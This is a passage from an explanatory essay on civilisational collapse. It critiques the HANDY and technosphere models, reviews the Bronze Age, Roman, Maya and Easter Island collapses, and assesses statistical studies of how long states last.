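The result about inequality rests on the strong assumptions that nobody moves between the classes, *k* never changes, and the elite keeps multiplying until the wealth is almost gone. If both classes have the same birth rate, their populations can stabilise only if they consume equally, so any richer class eventually ruins the society, however small it is at first. Motesharrei and colleagues found a stable unequal society only by cutting *k* to 10 and setting birth rates at 6.5 per cent for commoners and 2 per cent for elites. Real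 elites lose members to poverty, have fewer children or face revolts that reduce their share. Shillor and Ali Kadhim (2023) added movement between the classes and separated renewable from non-renewable resources. Their model can settle into a steady state, oscillate or collapse.

Tainter harshly criticised the study in Discover's *Judging the Merits of a Media-Hyped 'Collapse' Study*. He objected that the paper never defines collapse, that it mixes different kinds of historical events, and that there is no evidence that elite consumption caused any ancient society to collapse. He added that a modeller who has chosen the assumptions can easily program the expected outcome. The anthropologist Steve Rayner pointed out that some of the civilisations the paper lists as having collapsed, such as Egypt's, had lasted thousands of years.

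Motesharrei and colleagues answer part of the criticism by describing their runs as thought experiments and acknowledging that a fixed *k* and a single stock of "nature" are limitations. But they also write that their results agree with the historical record, although they did not fit the model to data from any past society. Press reports gave the paper extra authority by crediting it to NASA, which stated that it had not solicited, directed or reviewed the paper.

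### The 2026 technosphere model

World3 and HANDY mainly simulate how a society collapses. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) also models what happens afterwards, partly to estimate how often a distant observer could detect a technological civilisation. The model tracks technology and resources over 1,000 years. Each year, technology grows by a fixed amount and resources shrink by a fixed amount. Civilisation collapses when resources run out or when a disaster strikes, which has a constant probability each year.

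After a collapse, civilisation is inactive for a set number of years, the recovery delay. Activity then resumes with a set share of the original resources, the recovery fraction. The duty cycle is the share of the 1,000 years in which civilisation is active. Blanco and colleagues ran each of ten imagined futures 200 times, varying most of the parameters slightly. Five of the futures show the range of results.

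| Scenario | Starting resources | Used per year | Recovery delay (years) | Recovery fraction | Disaster risk per year | Duty cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Age | 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Transhumanism | 2,500 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.05% | 0.99 |
| Ouroboros | 800 | 1.3 | 70 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Restoration | 400 | 1.5 | 60 | 0.20 | 0.1% | 0.57 |
| Living with the Land | 600 | 2.5 | 100 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.38 |

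The last duty cycle can be checked by hand. The initial resources last 600 / 2.5 = 240 years. After 100 inactive years, civilisation restarts with a tenth of the original stock, or 60 units, which last 24 years. Each later cycle therefore takes 124 years. Six of them fit into the remaining 760 years, and the 16 years left over are inactive. The active years total 240 + 6 × 24 = 384, which gives a duty cycle of 0.384, compared with an average of 0.381 in the simulations.

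Raising the recovery fraction in this scenario from 0.1 to 0.8 would make each later active period last 192 years and raise the duty cycle to 0.70. Blanco and colleagues found that the recovery fraction and the rate of resource use mattered most in every scenario that collapsed except Sword of Damocles, a high-technology future in which the 0.5 per cent annual risk of disaster mattered most. They suggest that stores of knowledge and seeds could raise the recovery fraction.

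The results follow almost directly from the table of inputs. Golden Age cannot collapse, because it uses up no resources and faces no disasters. Resources never regrow while civilisation is active, so any society that uses them fast enough must collapse at a predictable time. Living with the Land, which is meant to be a low-impact society, has the highest rate of resource use of all ten. Technology affects nothing else in the model, so the share that survives a collapse made almost no difference to the results. Blanco and colleagues say they did not base their values for collapse and recovery on empirical observation. Their conclusion that a civilisation's fate depends less on luck than on design therefore largely restates their assumptions.

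*A 1,000-Year Simulation Reveals What Could Save Civilization From Collapse* (Vartan, 2026) brought the work to a wider audience in September. It reports the same study, with ten scenarios and 200 runs of each, so it adds no independent evidence.

### Dates and probabilities

Such models can show that a mechanism is possible. In World3, growth, limits and delays are enough to cause a collapse, even without a war or a foolish ruler. In HANDY, stored wealth can also hide the damage until it is too late to adjust smoothly. Anyone who thinks people would always notice a limit soon enough has to explain why these delays are shorter in reality, or why prices and foresight would overcome them.

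Going from these models to a date or a probability is a much bigger step. Seven of Blanco and colleagues' ten scenarios collapsed in every run, but this does not make collapse 70 per cent likely, because they chose the scenarios to explore contrasting futures, not to reflect how likely each one was. Running a scenario 200 times shows only how much its result varies when the inputs change a little.

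Changing a model's equations can change the outcome. Earth4All, the successor to World3, divides the world into regions and includes inequality and social tension. Nebel and colleagues describe its pessimistic scenario as one in which social tensions rise and well-being declines, but the main variables do not fall sharply. Earth4All (2024) describes the model's business-as-usual estimates as "back-of-the envelope sketches" of the order of magnitude, which depend on the model's structure and parameters.

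## Four ancient collapses and what followed them

World3 is a poor guide to what people do once output falls, so evidence about that stage has to come from societies that went through it. Four cases come up in almost every discussion of collapse, and they have less in common than the word suggests.

| Case | What ended | How fast | Population loss | What survived | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
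| Late Bronze Age | Palace governments in Greece, the Hittite Empire, writing in Greece | About 50 years | Perhaps half in Greece | Egypt, Assyria, Cyprus, the Phoenician ports | About 400 years in Greece |
| Western Rome | The western government, bulk trade, most large cities | About 80 years for the government, centuries for the economy | Uncertain, but rural sites fell by half or more in many regions | The eastern empire, the Church, Latin | 600 to 800 years for population |
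| Classic Maya | Kings and cities in the southern lowlands | About 300 years | Most of the south, through death and migration | Northern cities, writing, Maya languages | Much of the south stayed thinly settled until modern times |
| Easter Island | Most of the population, the island's script | About 15 years, from 1862 | More than 95% | The Rapanui people and their language | More than a century |

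The last row describes the 1860s and 1870s, because the earlier collapse that made Easter Island famous probably never happened.

### The Late Bronze Age

In the thirteenth century BC, the kingdoms around the eastern Mediterranean depended on one another for copper, tin, timber and food. The Greek kings of this period, whom archaeologists call Mycenaean, ruled from palaces where clerks recorded taxes and rations on clay tablets in Linear B, a script for an early form of Greek. Within about fifty years the palaces were gone, nobody wrote Linear B any more, and the Hittite Empire in what is now Turkey had broken up.

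In *1177 B.C.* (2014), the archaeologist Eric Cline attributes the Late Bronze Age collapse in the eastern Mediterranean to earthquakes, wars, revolts and a changing climate, which struck in close succession. In an essay for Aeon, Kemp treats Cline's account as an early example of network fragility, because the trade that made the kingdoms prosperous also spread trouble between them.

Older accounts exaggerated the violence. The historian Robert Drews wrote that almost every significant city in the region was destroyed within forty or fifty years. Jesse Millek later examined 153 reported destructions at 148 sites and rejected 94, because earlier scholars had misdated them, assumed them on little evidence, or described events that never happened. Athens, Knossos and Tyre are among the rejected cases. That still leaves 59 destructions, and hardly any trace of palace government survived in Greece.

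The death toll is harder to estimate. Up to 90 per cent of the small settlements in the Peloponnese, in southern Greece, lost their inhabitants. In *The rewards of ruin*, Kemp cites estimates that the population fell by 40 to 60 per cent across Greece and by up to 75 per cent in Babylonia. He considers these figures uncertain and probably too high, since many of the missing people may have moved.

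Neighbouring societies fared very differently, as Cline's *After 1177 B.C.* (2024) describes. Egypt defeated several invasions, but the wars nearly bankrupted it, and over about a century it withdrew from its possessions in the southern Levant. Cline thinks that Egypt merely coped, while Assyria and Babylonia adapted. Cyprus and the Phoenician ports on the coast of modern Lebanon did best. They became freer to act as the great powers weakened, and their merchants went on to trade across the Mediterranean.

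The loss of writing in Greece shows how easily a skill can disappear when few people have it. Only palace clerks needed Linear B, and once there were no palaces to keep accounts for, they had no reason to teach it. Greeks did not write again until about the eighth century BC, when they adapted the Phoenician alphabet. The Phoenicians had come through the crisis, so the Greek recovery is poor evidence that people would have reinvented writing if every literate society had failed together.

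### Western Rome

The last emperor in Italy lost his throne in 476, after the western government had been losing provinces for most of a century. Writers often show how fast it fell by citing the area of the Roman Empire, which was 4.4 million square kilometres in 390 and 2 million in 395. The empire therefore seems to have lost more than half its land in five years.

The Roman Empire's apparent loss of 2.4 million square kilometres between 390 and 395 comes from comparing the area of the whole empire with that of its western half alone. The emperor Theodosius died in January 395, and his two sons took over an eastern and a western half. The eastern half, left out of the figure for 395, had its own emperor, and its government lasted, with interruptions, for another thousand years.

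The figures are also rough. Published areas for 390 range from 3.4 to 4.4 million square kilometres. Many such numbers go back to lists by the political scientist Rein Taagepera, and Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera’s Lists of Largest Empires* (2020) warns that these rest on research from the 1970s and earlier. Roncone's *An Analysis of the Surface Area of the Western Roman Empire* (2012) remeasured the West province by province. For every date, it counted only territories that went to the western half when the empire was divided in 395, so that the division would not look like a loss of land. Even then, it is often unclear when a territory was lost. Roman troops began to leave Britain in 383, for example, but Roman officials governed the island for years after that.

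Historians disagree much more about what the fall meant for the people who lived through it. One school, whose best-known member is Peter Brown, studies religion, language and culture, and describes a gradual transformation. Its opponents mostly work from archaeology. In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), Bryan Ward-Perkins measured the decline by pottery, small copper coins, population and everyday writing, and concluded that it was a catastrophe. In ACOUP's *Collections* (2022), a series of blog posts, the historian Bret Devereaux finds much continuity in culture and a mixed picture in institutions, but sides with Ward-Perkins on the economy.

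Under Roman rule, potters at La Graufesenque in southern France sold tableware as far away as Scotland and Libya, and some of it reached ordinary households. After the western empire fell, people there had fewer imported goods and built with wood and thatch instead of tiles. Cattle stood about 115.5 centimetres high before the Romans, 120 under them and 112 in the early Middle Ages. In Italy the number of animal bones at excavated sites, a rough guide to how much meat people ate, fell fastest between 450 and 550.

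The city of Rome shrank from about a million people to about 30,000. Many left when the free grain stopped, but the rural population does not seem to have grown. Archaeologists who map pottery scattered across fields find that the number of rural sites in most of the West fell from the late third or fourth century, often by half or more, and by three-quarters in one area near Rome. Some of this decline is an illusion, because a wooden hut with few pots is much harder to find than a tiled villa. ACOUP accepts this but thinks the decline is too steep and consistent for missed huts to explain all of it.

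Shipwrecks can be used to compare trade in the two halves of the empire. If ships were about equally likely to sink in every century, the number of wrecks indicates how much trade there was. The total count drops misleadingly from the second century, when merchants began to replace clay jars with barrels, which rot and leave no trace. The number of wrecks carrying stone, which doesn't rot, stayed level until about 400 and then fell. In the eastern Mediterranean, where the state survived, wrecks declined only modestly in the fourth and fifth centuries and recovered in the sixth. They fell more sharply after 650, once the eastern empire had lost Egypt and Syria. Trade therefore seems to have depended on political unity.

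Lead in the Greenland ice fits this less well. Smelting silver ore releases lead into the air, and some of it settles on the ice sheet, where new snow buries it each year. In an ice core, McConnell and colleagues (2018) found that lead emissions fell sharply during the great plagues of the second and third centuries and then stayed low for more than 500 years. By this measure, the main drop came some three centuries before the last western emperor. Lead emissions track mining and coinage rather than harvests, but together with the early decline in rural sites, they suggest that the fall of the government finished a contraction that had begun much earlier.

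Brown's answer to the archaeologists is that the empire had never been very rich, so it had little prosperity to lose. He described its economy as a "crude but vigorous pump", in which taxes and army supplies moved goods around an otherwise primitive market. The volume of trade makes this hard to accept in full. One hill in Rome is made of about 53 million discarded jars, most of which had held olive oil. The capital was exceptional, and the state organised part of its supply. But farmers in southern Spain could specialise in olives only while merchants or officials shipped the oil out and brought other goods in.

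When shipping became unsafe and coins scarce, such farmers had to grow a bit of everything on land that suited only some of it. They produced less with the same tools and fields, so they had less left over for draught animals and manure, which lowered later harvests too. ACOUP describes this as a move from a high equilibrium to a low one. Both are stable, which helps to explain why recovery took so long. The historian Bruce Frier estimates that the Danube region regained its Roman population around 1100, Gaul, Germany and Spain around 1200, and Italy around 1250.

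### The Classic Maya

Between about 750 and 1050, the Maya of the southern lowlands, in and around what is now northern Guatemala, stopped raising monuments to their kings and gradually left most of their cities. Dated inscriptions could end in one city generations before they ended in a neighbouring one. No single ruler or war explains the pattern, and many archaeologists blame a combination of drought and warfare.

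Other Maya cities prospered in the same period, especially in the northern Yucatán peninsula, where Chichén Itzá became a major power. Kemp stresses in an essay for Aeon that writing, trade and city life continued until after the Spanish arrived in the 1500s. The last independent Maya kingdom fell in 1697.

In the same essay, Kemp calls many historical collapses protracted and mild, and says that mortality in the Maya case rose by 10 to 15 per cent. If a rise of that size lasted for centuries, a region could lose most of its people without any generation noticing a catastrophe. Suppose that births and deaths each equalled 3 per cent of the population a year, and that deaths then rose by a tenth, to 3.3 per cent, while births stayed the same. The population would shrink by 0.3 per cent a year, and after three centuries 0.997³⁰⁰, or about 41 per cent, of it would remain. If deaths rose by 15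 per cent instead, about 26 per cent would remain.

Recent surveys have raised estimates of the Maya population before the collapse. Canuto, Estrada-Belli and colleagues (2018) surveyed 2,144 square kilometres of northern Guatemala using lidar, an airborne laser scanner that can map the ground beneath a forest. They counted 61,480 ancient structures, and from this estimated that the population of the central lowlands peaked at 7 to 11 million. Estrada-Belli and colleagues (2025) later estimated 9.5 to 16 million for the whole Maya lowlands.

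The scanner detects buildings, so researchers estimate the population by multiplying the number of buildings by the share that were homes, the share of homes in use at the same time and the number of people in each home. If 60 per cent of the homes were in use at once instead of 90 per cent, the estimate falls by a third. The high totals still make it harder to believe that most southerners moved north, because the northern cities would have had to take in millions of people.

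There is very little evidence of how ordinary people in the south fared. An abandoned region has no later cemeteries to compare with the earlier ones, and migrants' graves are hard to tell from those of their new neighbours. Some families stayed near lakes and rivers, but forest covered most of the old cities, and much of the area remained thinly populated into the twentieth century. Other Maya regions carried on, but recovery in the south took about a thousand years.

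### Easter Island

Diamond made Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, his main example of a society that destroyed itself. In *Collapse*, he argues that the islanders cut down their palm forest, partly to move their giant stone statues. Without trees, they could not build seagoing canoes, and their soil eroded. In his account, hunger then led to war and cannibalism, and the population fell steeply from perhaps 15,000 or more before the first Europeans landed in 1722.

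Easter Island lost its forest. Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo argue that rats, which had arrived with the first settlers, did much of the damage by eating the palm nuts. But losing the forest need not have caused starvation, because farmers grew sweet potatoes on the cleared land and covered their gardens with stones that kept the soil moist. Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024) used satellite images to map these gardens and found less than a square kilometre of them, far less than earlier surveys had suggested. An area that size would have supported a few thousand people, roughly as many as European visitors found, so the island may never have had a much larger population.

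Other researchers looked for the crash directly. DiNapoli, Rieth and colleagues (2020) analysed radiocarbon dates from the statues' stone platforms and concluded that islanders were still building platforms after 1722. Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024) sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders who lived between about 1670 and 1950. When a population shrinks to a few survivors, their descendants inherit long identical stretches of DNA from the same recent ancestors. The genomes showed no sign of a crash in the 1600s and fitted steady growth from the first settlement until the 1860s.

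Fifteen people is a small sample, although each genome carries traces of thousands of ancestors. Genetic methods also detect a severe crash more reliably than a moderate decline, so the island's population may have fallen moderately in some decades. But the gardens, platforms and genomes are three different kinds of evidence, and all three would have to be misleading for Diamond's account to be right.

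The real disaster was the arrival of slave raiders from Peru, who carried off about 1,500 islanders in 1862 and 1863. The few who returned brought smallpox, and others later emigrated. By 1877 only 111 people remained. As in Mycenaean Greece, the island lost its script when the few people who could read it died, and nobody today can read rongorongo, the island's carved signs. Kemp writes in Aeon that the islanders had lived sustainably until the raids. He is right about their numbers but passes over the loss of the forest. Easter Island therefore supports a narrower lesson than either he or Diamond draws, which is that people can ruin an ecosystem and still feed themselves for centuries.

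### Did collapse improve ordinary lives?

Kemp argues that the fall of a state often had upsides for most of its subjects. The surviving texts come from the small minority who could write, and they had the most to lose. He gives the example of Ankhtifi, a provincial governor whose tomb describes Egypt after the Old Kingdom fell around 2181 BC. According to the inscription, people in Upper Egypt were so hungry that they ate their own children. Archaeologists have found signs of drought and conflict, but none of cannibalism or mass death, and commoners' graves became richer. Ankhtifi had a motive to exaggerate, because a worse crisis would make his success in governing through it more impressive.

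To avoid relying on the texts, Kemp looks at skeletons. Children who are well fed and seldom ill grow into taller adults, so average height is a rough measure of a population's health. After the Late Bronze Age collapse, men across the eastern Mediterranean grew taller, and women's heights, which had already been rising slowly, rose faster. After the fall of Rome, skeletons from continental Europe were taller and had fewer bad teeth and diseased bones. Kemp suggests several reasons. Farmers no longer paid tax in grain and could eat a more varied diet. Fewer people lived in crowded cities, where infections spread. Labour was scarcer, so workers could demand more. The fall of an elite also reduced inequality.

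The evidence on people's height after Rome fell is fairly strong. Jongman, Jacobs and Klein Goldewijk (2019), in *Health and wealth in the Roman Empire*, collected measurements of more than 10,000 skeletons from across the empire, dating from 500 BC to AD 750. Few skeletons were complete, and formulas for estimating height from a single bone assume modern body proportions, which do not fit Roman bodies. Jongman and his colleagues therefore combined measurements of four long bones from the arms and legs into a single score. This score was lowest in the late first century AD, when the empire was near its peak, then rose slowly, and rose much faster from the fifth century. Koepke and Baten, using data from 314 European sites, found no increase in height under the empire and a rise in the fifth and sixth centuries.

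An earlier, smaller dataset of Jongman's showed thigh bones becoming much shorter in the fifth century, which would suggest the opposite conclusion about health. ACOUP first relied on that dataset, then added a note about the newer results.

Kemp also claims that Rome's subjects were 8 centimetres shorter than they might have been. This is weaker evidence, because it assumes that heights would have kept rising at the same rate as before Roman rule, which need not have happened.

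The timing is also a problem for Kemp's explanation. Body size began to recover in the second century, some 300 years before the western government fell, so the collapse cannot have started the recovery. Jongman and colleagues link body size to population density instead. The empire's population fell after an epidemic in 165, and fewer people in smaller cities meant fewer infections. The faster rise from the fifth century fits Kemp's account better, but depopulation could explain that too.

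Jongman and colleagues found that diet and possessions improved under the empire even as people's bodies got smaller. Workers' families in Roman Egypt earned about twice what they needed for subsistence in the early first century and about four times as much by the 160s. People in Italy and the provinces ate more meat, fruit and vegetables than those before or after them, and their houses more often had locks, hinges and window glass. They think the cities and trade routes that made Romans richer also harmed their health by spreading disease. If they are right, the fall left the survivors poorer but healthier, and whether their lives improved depends on how one weighs wealth against health.

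Cremation is another reason to doubt the skeletal evidence. Many Romans cremated their dead from the third century BC to the early or middle first century AD, and wealthy families may have done so more often. If richer people were taller, their absence from the graves would make the population of that period look shorter than it was. Jongman and colleagues doubt that this could explain the whole trend, because height would then have to differ more between classes than it did over time. ACOUP says cremation might explain it. Book and Sword's *The Key Question in the Fall of the Roman Empire* disagrees sharply, saying that no other ancient historian its author had met would see the skeletal evidence and deny that Roman health had gone badly wrong. Cremation could more easily explain the low point in height than the rapid rise from the fifth century, when burial had long been normal.

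The eastern empire is a useful comparison because its government survived. If the fall of the state improved health, people in the West should have gained more than people in the East. The scores roughly fit this, as the eastern ones stayed low or even declined in late antiquity. But only about 530 of the skeletons came from the East, nearly half of them from Judaea, so this is a hint at most.

Even a real rise in average height can mislead, because the survivors of a disaster are not a random sample. Imagine a town of 500 adults who are 170 centimetres tall and 500 who are 164 centimetres tall because they went hungry as children. The average is 167. A famine then kills 100 of the taller group and 400 of the shorter one. The average among the survivors is

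(400 × 170 + 100 × 164) / 500 = 168.8 centimetres.

The average has risen by almost 2 centimetres although nobody has grown. This effect soon fades, since the survivors' children grow as tall as their own food and health allow, so it cannot explain an increase that lasts for centuries. A lasting increase can still depend on the deaths, because when many people have died, the rest have more land each and catch fewer infections, as happened after the Black Death. Their gains are real, but they don't show whether the people who died would have called the collapse an improvement.

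Kemp replies that most of the missing people had probably moved, as most people do in modern wars. The Syrian civil war displaced about twenty times as many people as it killed. This is a good reason to distrust the highest death tolls. But ancient refugees could not count on foreign aid, and those who died on the road left few graves for archaeologists to find. Violence also rose in at least one of the four cases. Kemp cites a study of 3,539 skeletons from the Near East that found one wave of injuries when the first states formed and another when the Bronze Age empires collapsed. He blames the second wave on armed men who were trying to build new states, and he may be right.

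Other signs of health are just as hard to interpret. A long illness can scar the bones, but a fast one kills before scars form, so a skeleton without lesions may belong to someone who was healthy or someone who died quickly. Kemp treats women's increasing height after the Bronze Age as a sign of better lives, but he treats their decreasing height after the Black Death the same way, arguing that better-fed girls reach puberty earlier and stop growing sooner. Both interpretations may be correct, but if either change can mean improvement, women's height alone can't show whether their lives improved.

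Ages at death avoid some of these problems. *Urban survival, population dynamics and historical transitions in Thessaloniki (316 BC-AD 1500)* (Aidonis, Kakasa and colleagues, 2026) examines skeletons from a Greek city that stayed inhabited through many changes of rule. Most were found during construction of the city's metro. The researchers could date 664 of the 846 people. They excluded children under ten, whose fragile bones often do not survive, and estimated the others' ages at death.

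| Period | Average age at death of those who reached ten |
|---|---|
| Hellenistic (from 316 BC) | 39.6 |
| Roman (from 31 BC) | 39.5 |
| Early Byzantine (from 324) | 38.3 |
| Middle Byzantine (from 842) | 37.2 |
| Late Byzantine (from 1204) | 38.3 |
| Post-Byzantine (from 1430) | 28.1 |

For 1,700 years, conquests, sieges and plagues, including Rome's absorption of the Macedonian kingdom, had no clear effect on average lifespan in Thessaloniki. The average then fell by ten years after a plague, a long siege and the Ottoman conquest of 1430. Here people died much younger when a government's rule ended, contrary to Kemp's pattern.

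Both results are less certain than they look. The samples are so small that the study could have missed a real change of about four years between the Roman and Early Byzantine periods, and a two-year plague would hardly show among burials spread over five centuries. The survival analysis includes only 51 people from the last group. Aidonis and colleagues note that the city had shrunk to about 7,000 inhabitants and that the Ottomans resettled it by force. Men outnumbered women in the graves by more than two to one, and no one whose age the researchers could estimate closely had reached 50. If many of the newcomers were young men, more of the dead would be young even if the city were no more dangerous than before, so part of the drop may reflect who moved in.

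The evidence therefore supports a limited version of Kemp's claim. The fall of a state often freed its subjects from taxes and sometimes from slavery, and the people who lived in western Europe after Rome fell were probably healthier, though poorer. But collapse may still have been bad for the generation that lived through it. Kemp expects the benefits to disappear where people rely on the state and the state serves them well. In Aeon, he compares the New York blackout of July 1977, when arson and looting broke out and police arrested 4,500 people, with 1877, when most New Yorkers would not have noticed a loss of electricity.

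## Statistics from hundreds of past societies

If danger builds up inside a society over time, as Tainter, Turchin and Kemp all expect, old states should be more likely to end than young ones. If states fall mostly through bad luck, age should make no difference. Four famous cases can't settle this, because historians study them for their dramatic endings. Several researchers have therefore collected the lifespans of dozens or hundreds of states to test whether age matters.

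### Does a state's risk rise with age?

These studies rely mainly on survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study deaths and engineers use to study breakdowns. For each age, it gives the hazard, which is the chance that something that has lasted that long will end in the next unit of time. The table tracks 100 imaginary states.

| Age (years) | States at the start | Ended in this period | Hazard per 50 years |
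|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 50–100 | 90 | 18 | 20% |
| 100–150 | 72 | 18 | 25% |
| 150–200 | 54 | 16 | 30% |
| 200–250 | 38 | 11 | 29% |
| 250–300 | 27 | 8 | 30% |

Of the 38 states that reach their third century, half end during it, compared with 47 per cent of those that reach their second. The number of states ending falls from 34 in the second century to 19 in the third because fewer states survive that long. If age made no difference to a state's risk of ending, the figures in the last column would be about the same in every row.

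Using Taagepera's lists of empires between 3000 BC and AD 600, Samuel Arbesman found in 2011 that an empire's risk of ending did not change with its age. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, reports that the sample contained 42 empires and that an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. The typical lifespan was about 220 years, which implies a 1/220 risk of ending each year, or 0.45 per cent. However, Arbesman could have missed a moderate effect of age, because splitting 42 empires into five age groups would leave only eight or nine endings in each, and chance alone can easily shift a count that small by a third.

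*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) analysed 324 states from between 2000 BC and AD 1800. A state's risk of collapse rose steeply over its first two centuries or so, then stayed roughly level. In people, by contrast, the risk of dying keeps doubling every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). This difference is why hardly anyone lives much past 100, while a few states have lasted for many centuries.

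Kemp, who worked on the study, describes several checks in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025). The team repeated the analysis on 291 polities from the Seshat databank and found a similar curve, though this check is not fully independent because Seshat was one of the main sources for their own dataset. When they left out dynasties, which tend to be short-lived because heirs quarrel or family lines die out, the hazard still rose. Where historians dispute when a state began or ended, the team used both the highest and the lowest estimates.

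The curve is flat after 200 years, so a state of 500 is in no more danger than a state of 200. Journalists have often misread this. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) quotes the study's conclusion that new states have "some benefit of youth", which fades over two centuries, but the "shelf life" in its title implies that a state is about to expire when it turns 200.

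Scheffer and colleagues suggest that environmental damage, growing complexity, rising inequality and extractive institutions could each weaken a state over about two centuries. Their list includes both Tainter's explanation and Kemp's, and the curve can't be used to decide between them, because any slow process would produce the same shape. In Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), Scheffer said that the form of government made very little difference to a state's chances of survival. This doesn't support the claim that democratic participation makes societies more resilient, though few of the 324 states can have had much of it.

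There is some separate evidence of weakening. A system close to a tipping point often recovers more slowly from disturbances. Suppose a drought kills a fifth of a population, which then recovers a tenth of the remaining loss each year. It regains half the loss in under seven years. At only 2 per cent a year, that takes 34 years, and the next drought is much more likely to hit while the population is still weak.

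Researchers have found such slowing among the first farmers of Europe and among the Pueblo maize farmers of what is now the south-western United States. Pueblo societies went through cycles of growth and contraction that ended around 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, or every 195 years on average. Shortly before these crises, populations recovered more slowly from droughts and other shocks. In *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (2021), Scheffer and other researchers suggest that a society resists change because its elite benefits from the status quo, people hate to abandon what they have invested in, and few like to defy majority opinion. Once trust in the old ways breaks, distrust can be just as contagious. They add that breaks in the archaeological record may often reflect a social transformation rather than a fall in population.

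These examples fit the theory, but they come from farming communities, not from the states in the dataset. Scheffer concedes that the examples are not conclusive and that comparable data don't exist for most premodern states.

### Studies that find no ageing

Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, used a different list, of 168 empires, and got the same result as Arbesman. The average lifespan was 298 years, the standard deviation 310 and the median 210. These figures are consistent with a constant hazard, under which the standard deviation equals the average and the median is 0.69 times the average, or about 207 years. A formal test found no significant departure from a constant hazard (p = 0.71), though Ciliberti notes that this does not prove the hazard is constant. The test is also less likely to detect a departure than it should be, because the average of the theoretical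 curve was calculated from the same 168 lifespans.

*Contact Inequality* (2020), a paper by astronomers who wanted a model for the lifetimes of alien civilisations, also found that a constant hazard fits past human ones, with an average lifetime of 336 years. It warns that its sample is neither representative nor unbiased. Harper's *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences* finds the opposite for civilisations between 3000 BC and AD 1000. In that sample, survival follows what ecologists call a Type I pattern, in which most members live to a fairly advanced age and then die off quickly, as people in rich countries do.

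Some of the disagreement comes from deciding what counts as one state. Ciliberti's list counts the Roman Empire as a single entity but gives each Chinese dynasty its own entry. Its five longest-lived members include Elam, in ancient Iran, which lasted about 2,000 years, and the Republic of Venice, which lasted more than 1,000. Kemp left Elam and the Venetian Empire out of the Mortality of States data because their dates or statehood were too uncertain. Including or excluding a few very old states makes a big difference to the estimated hazard at high ages, where there is little other data.

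States missing from a database can also make the risk of ending appear to rise with age when it doesn't. Suppose there were 1,000 states, and a fifth of those remaining ended in every half-century, whatever their age. In the first 50 years, 200 would end. If half of those 200 left too little trace for historians to list them, the database would contain 900 states, of which 100, or 11 per cent, ended in the first half-century. Of the 800 that remained, 160, or 20 per cent, would end in the second, so the risk would seem to almost double with age.

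This is a real concern because Kemp counted a polity as a state only if its institutions could work without relying on its ruler's charisma. That rule is sensible, but it tends to leave out kingdoms that fell apart when their founder died, and these would have raised the hazard in the first few decades. Historians are much less likely to have overlooked many states that lasted 100 or 150 years, so missing states explain the start of the rise better than the rest of it.

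A different bias can hide ageing. Suppose half of all states have a constant hazard of 0.2 per cent a year and the other half have a constant hazard of 1 per cent. The average hazard starts at 0.6 per cent. After 200 years, 67 per cent of the sturdy states survive but only 13 per cent of the fragile ones, so the average among survivors has fallen to 0.33 per cent, although no state has become safer. If every state were also growing weaker, the two effects could cancel out and produce the flat line that Arbesman and Ciliberti found. The faster loss of fragile states might also explain why Scheffer's curve levels off.

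Some ageing seems more likely than none, since Scheffer and colleagues had the largest sample and the hazard still rose when dynasties were excluded. But the size of the effect depends heavily on which states are included.

### What an end date records

The larger problem for understanding collapse is what these studies count as the end of a state. The full Mortality of States dataset covers more than 440 states from 3100 BC to 2021. Kemp defines a state as a set of centralised institutions that impose rules on the people of a territory and extract resources from them by coercion. Kemp and an assistant, Oscar Rousham, took most of the dates from Taagepera's surveys, Seshat, an encyclopedia of empires and a database of modern wars. The dates follow common expert opinion rather than a fixed threshold, and experts seldom explain what they mean by the end of a state.

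An end date in the dataset can mark the complete loss of a state's political, economic and social institutions, or just a change of government or ruling family. Rome, for example, changed its form of government when the Republic became the Empire, and China changed its ruling family when a warlord seized the throne. Kemp has flagged the Chinese cases and wants to separate true collapses from cases where one elite replaced another, but the dataset does not yet do this.

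The statistics also leave out some of the best-known collapses. Kemp excluded 30 polities, including the Maya, the Indus civilisation, Minoan Crete and Easter Island, because experts disagreed about their dates or because it was unclear whether they were states. These decisions were defensible, since the Maya had many kingdoms that ended at different times and Easter Island may never have had a state. But as a result, the statistics include many coups and omit several of the societies that first made people worry about collapse.

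The hazard of state termination is the sum of the risks of each kind of ending. Suppose a young state has a 0.25 per cent chance each year of ending through conquest or a coup, and a 0.05 per cent chance of collapsing. Its total hazard is 0.3 per cent. If the risk of conquest or a coup rises to 0.55 per cent as the state ages, the total doubles to 0.6 per cent, even though the risk of collapse has not changed. Scheffer's curve would look the same if both risks had doubled.

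Nobody has measured what share of states ended through annexation and what share through internal crisis, but one simulation gives an idea. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (Bennett, 2022) models the growth of farming states in the Old World using a version of Turchin's theory. Growing neighbours annexed 70 per cent of the simulated states, and the other 30 per cent broke down through internal crises. The largest empires all broke down internally, because no rival was big enough to conquer them. States that formed after a crisis lasted only about 200 years, because they began with a large population and soon had more candidates for the elite than it could absorb. This lifespan matches Scheffer's two centuries, but the match is suggestive at best because Bennett built Turchin's mechanism into the model.

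Size offered empires little protection. Kemp found that those larger than a million square kilometres lasted 155 years on average, NZCity reports.

Scheffer and colleagues excluded states founded in modern times because many still exist and because politics since 1800 has worked differently. In a University of Exeter press release, Scheffer nevertheless argues that modern societies can't expect to be immune to the mechanisms that destabilised earlier ones. That is reasonable for governments, but it doesn't show that a modern country's food and electricity supplies become more fragile as its constitution gets older.

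### The rise and shrinkage of empires

Following an empire's territory over its whole life avoids the need to pick a single end date. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, fitted one equation to fourteen empires, from the Mongols and the British to Napoleon's France:

change in territory per year = *r* × territory × (1 − exp(*αt*)).

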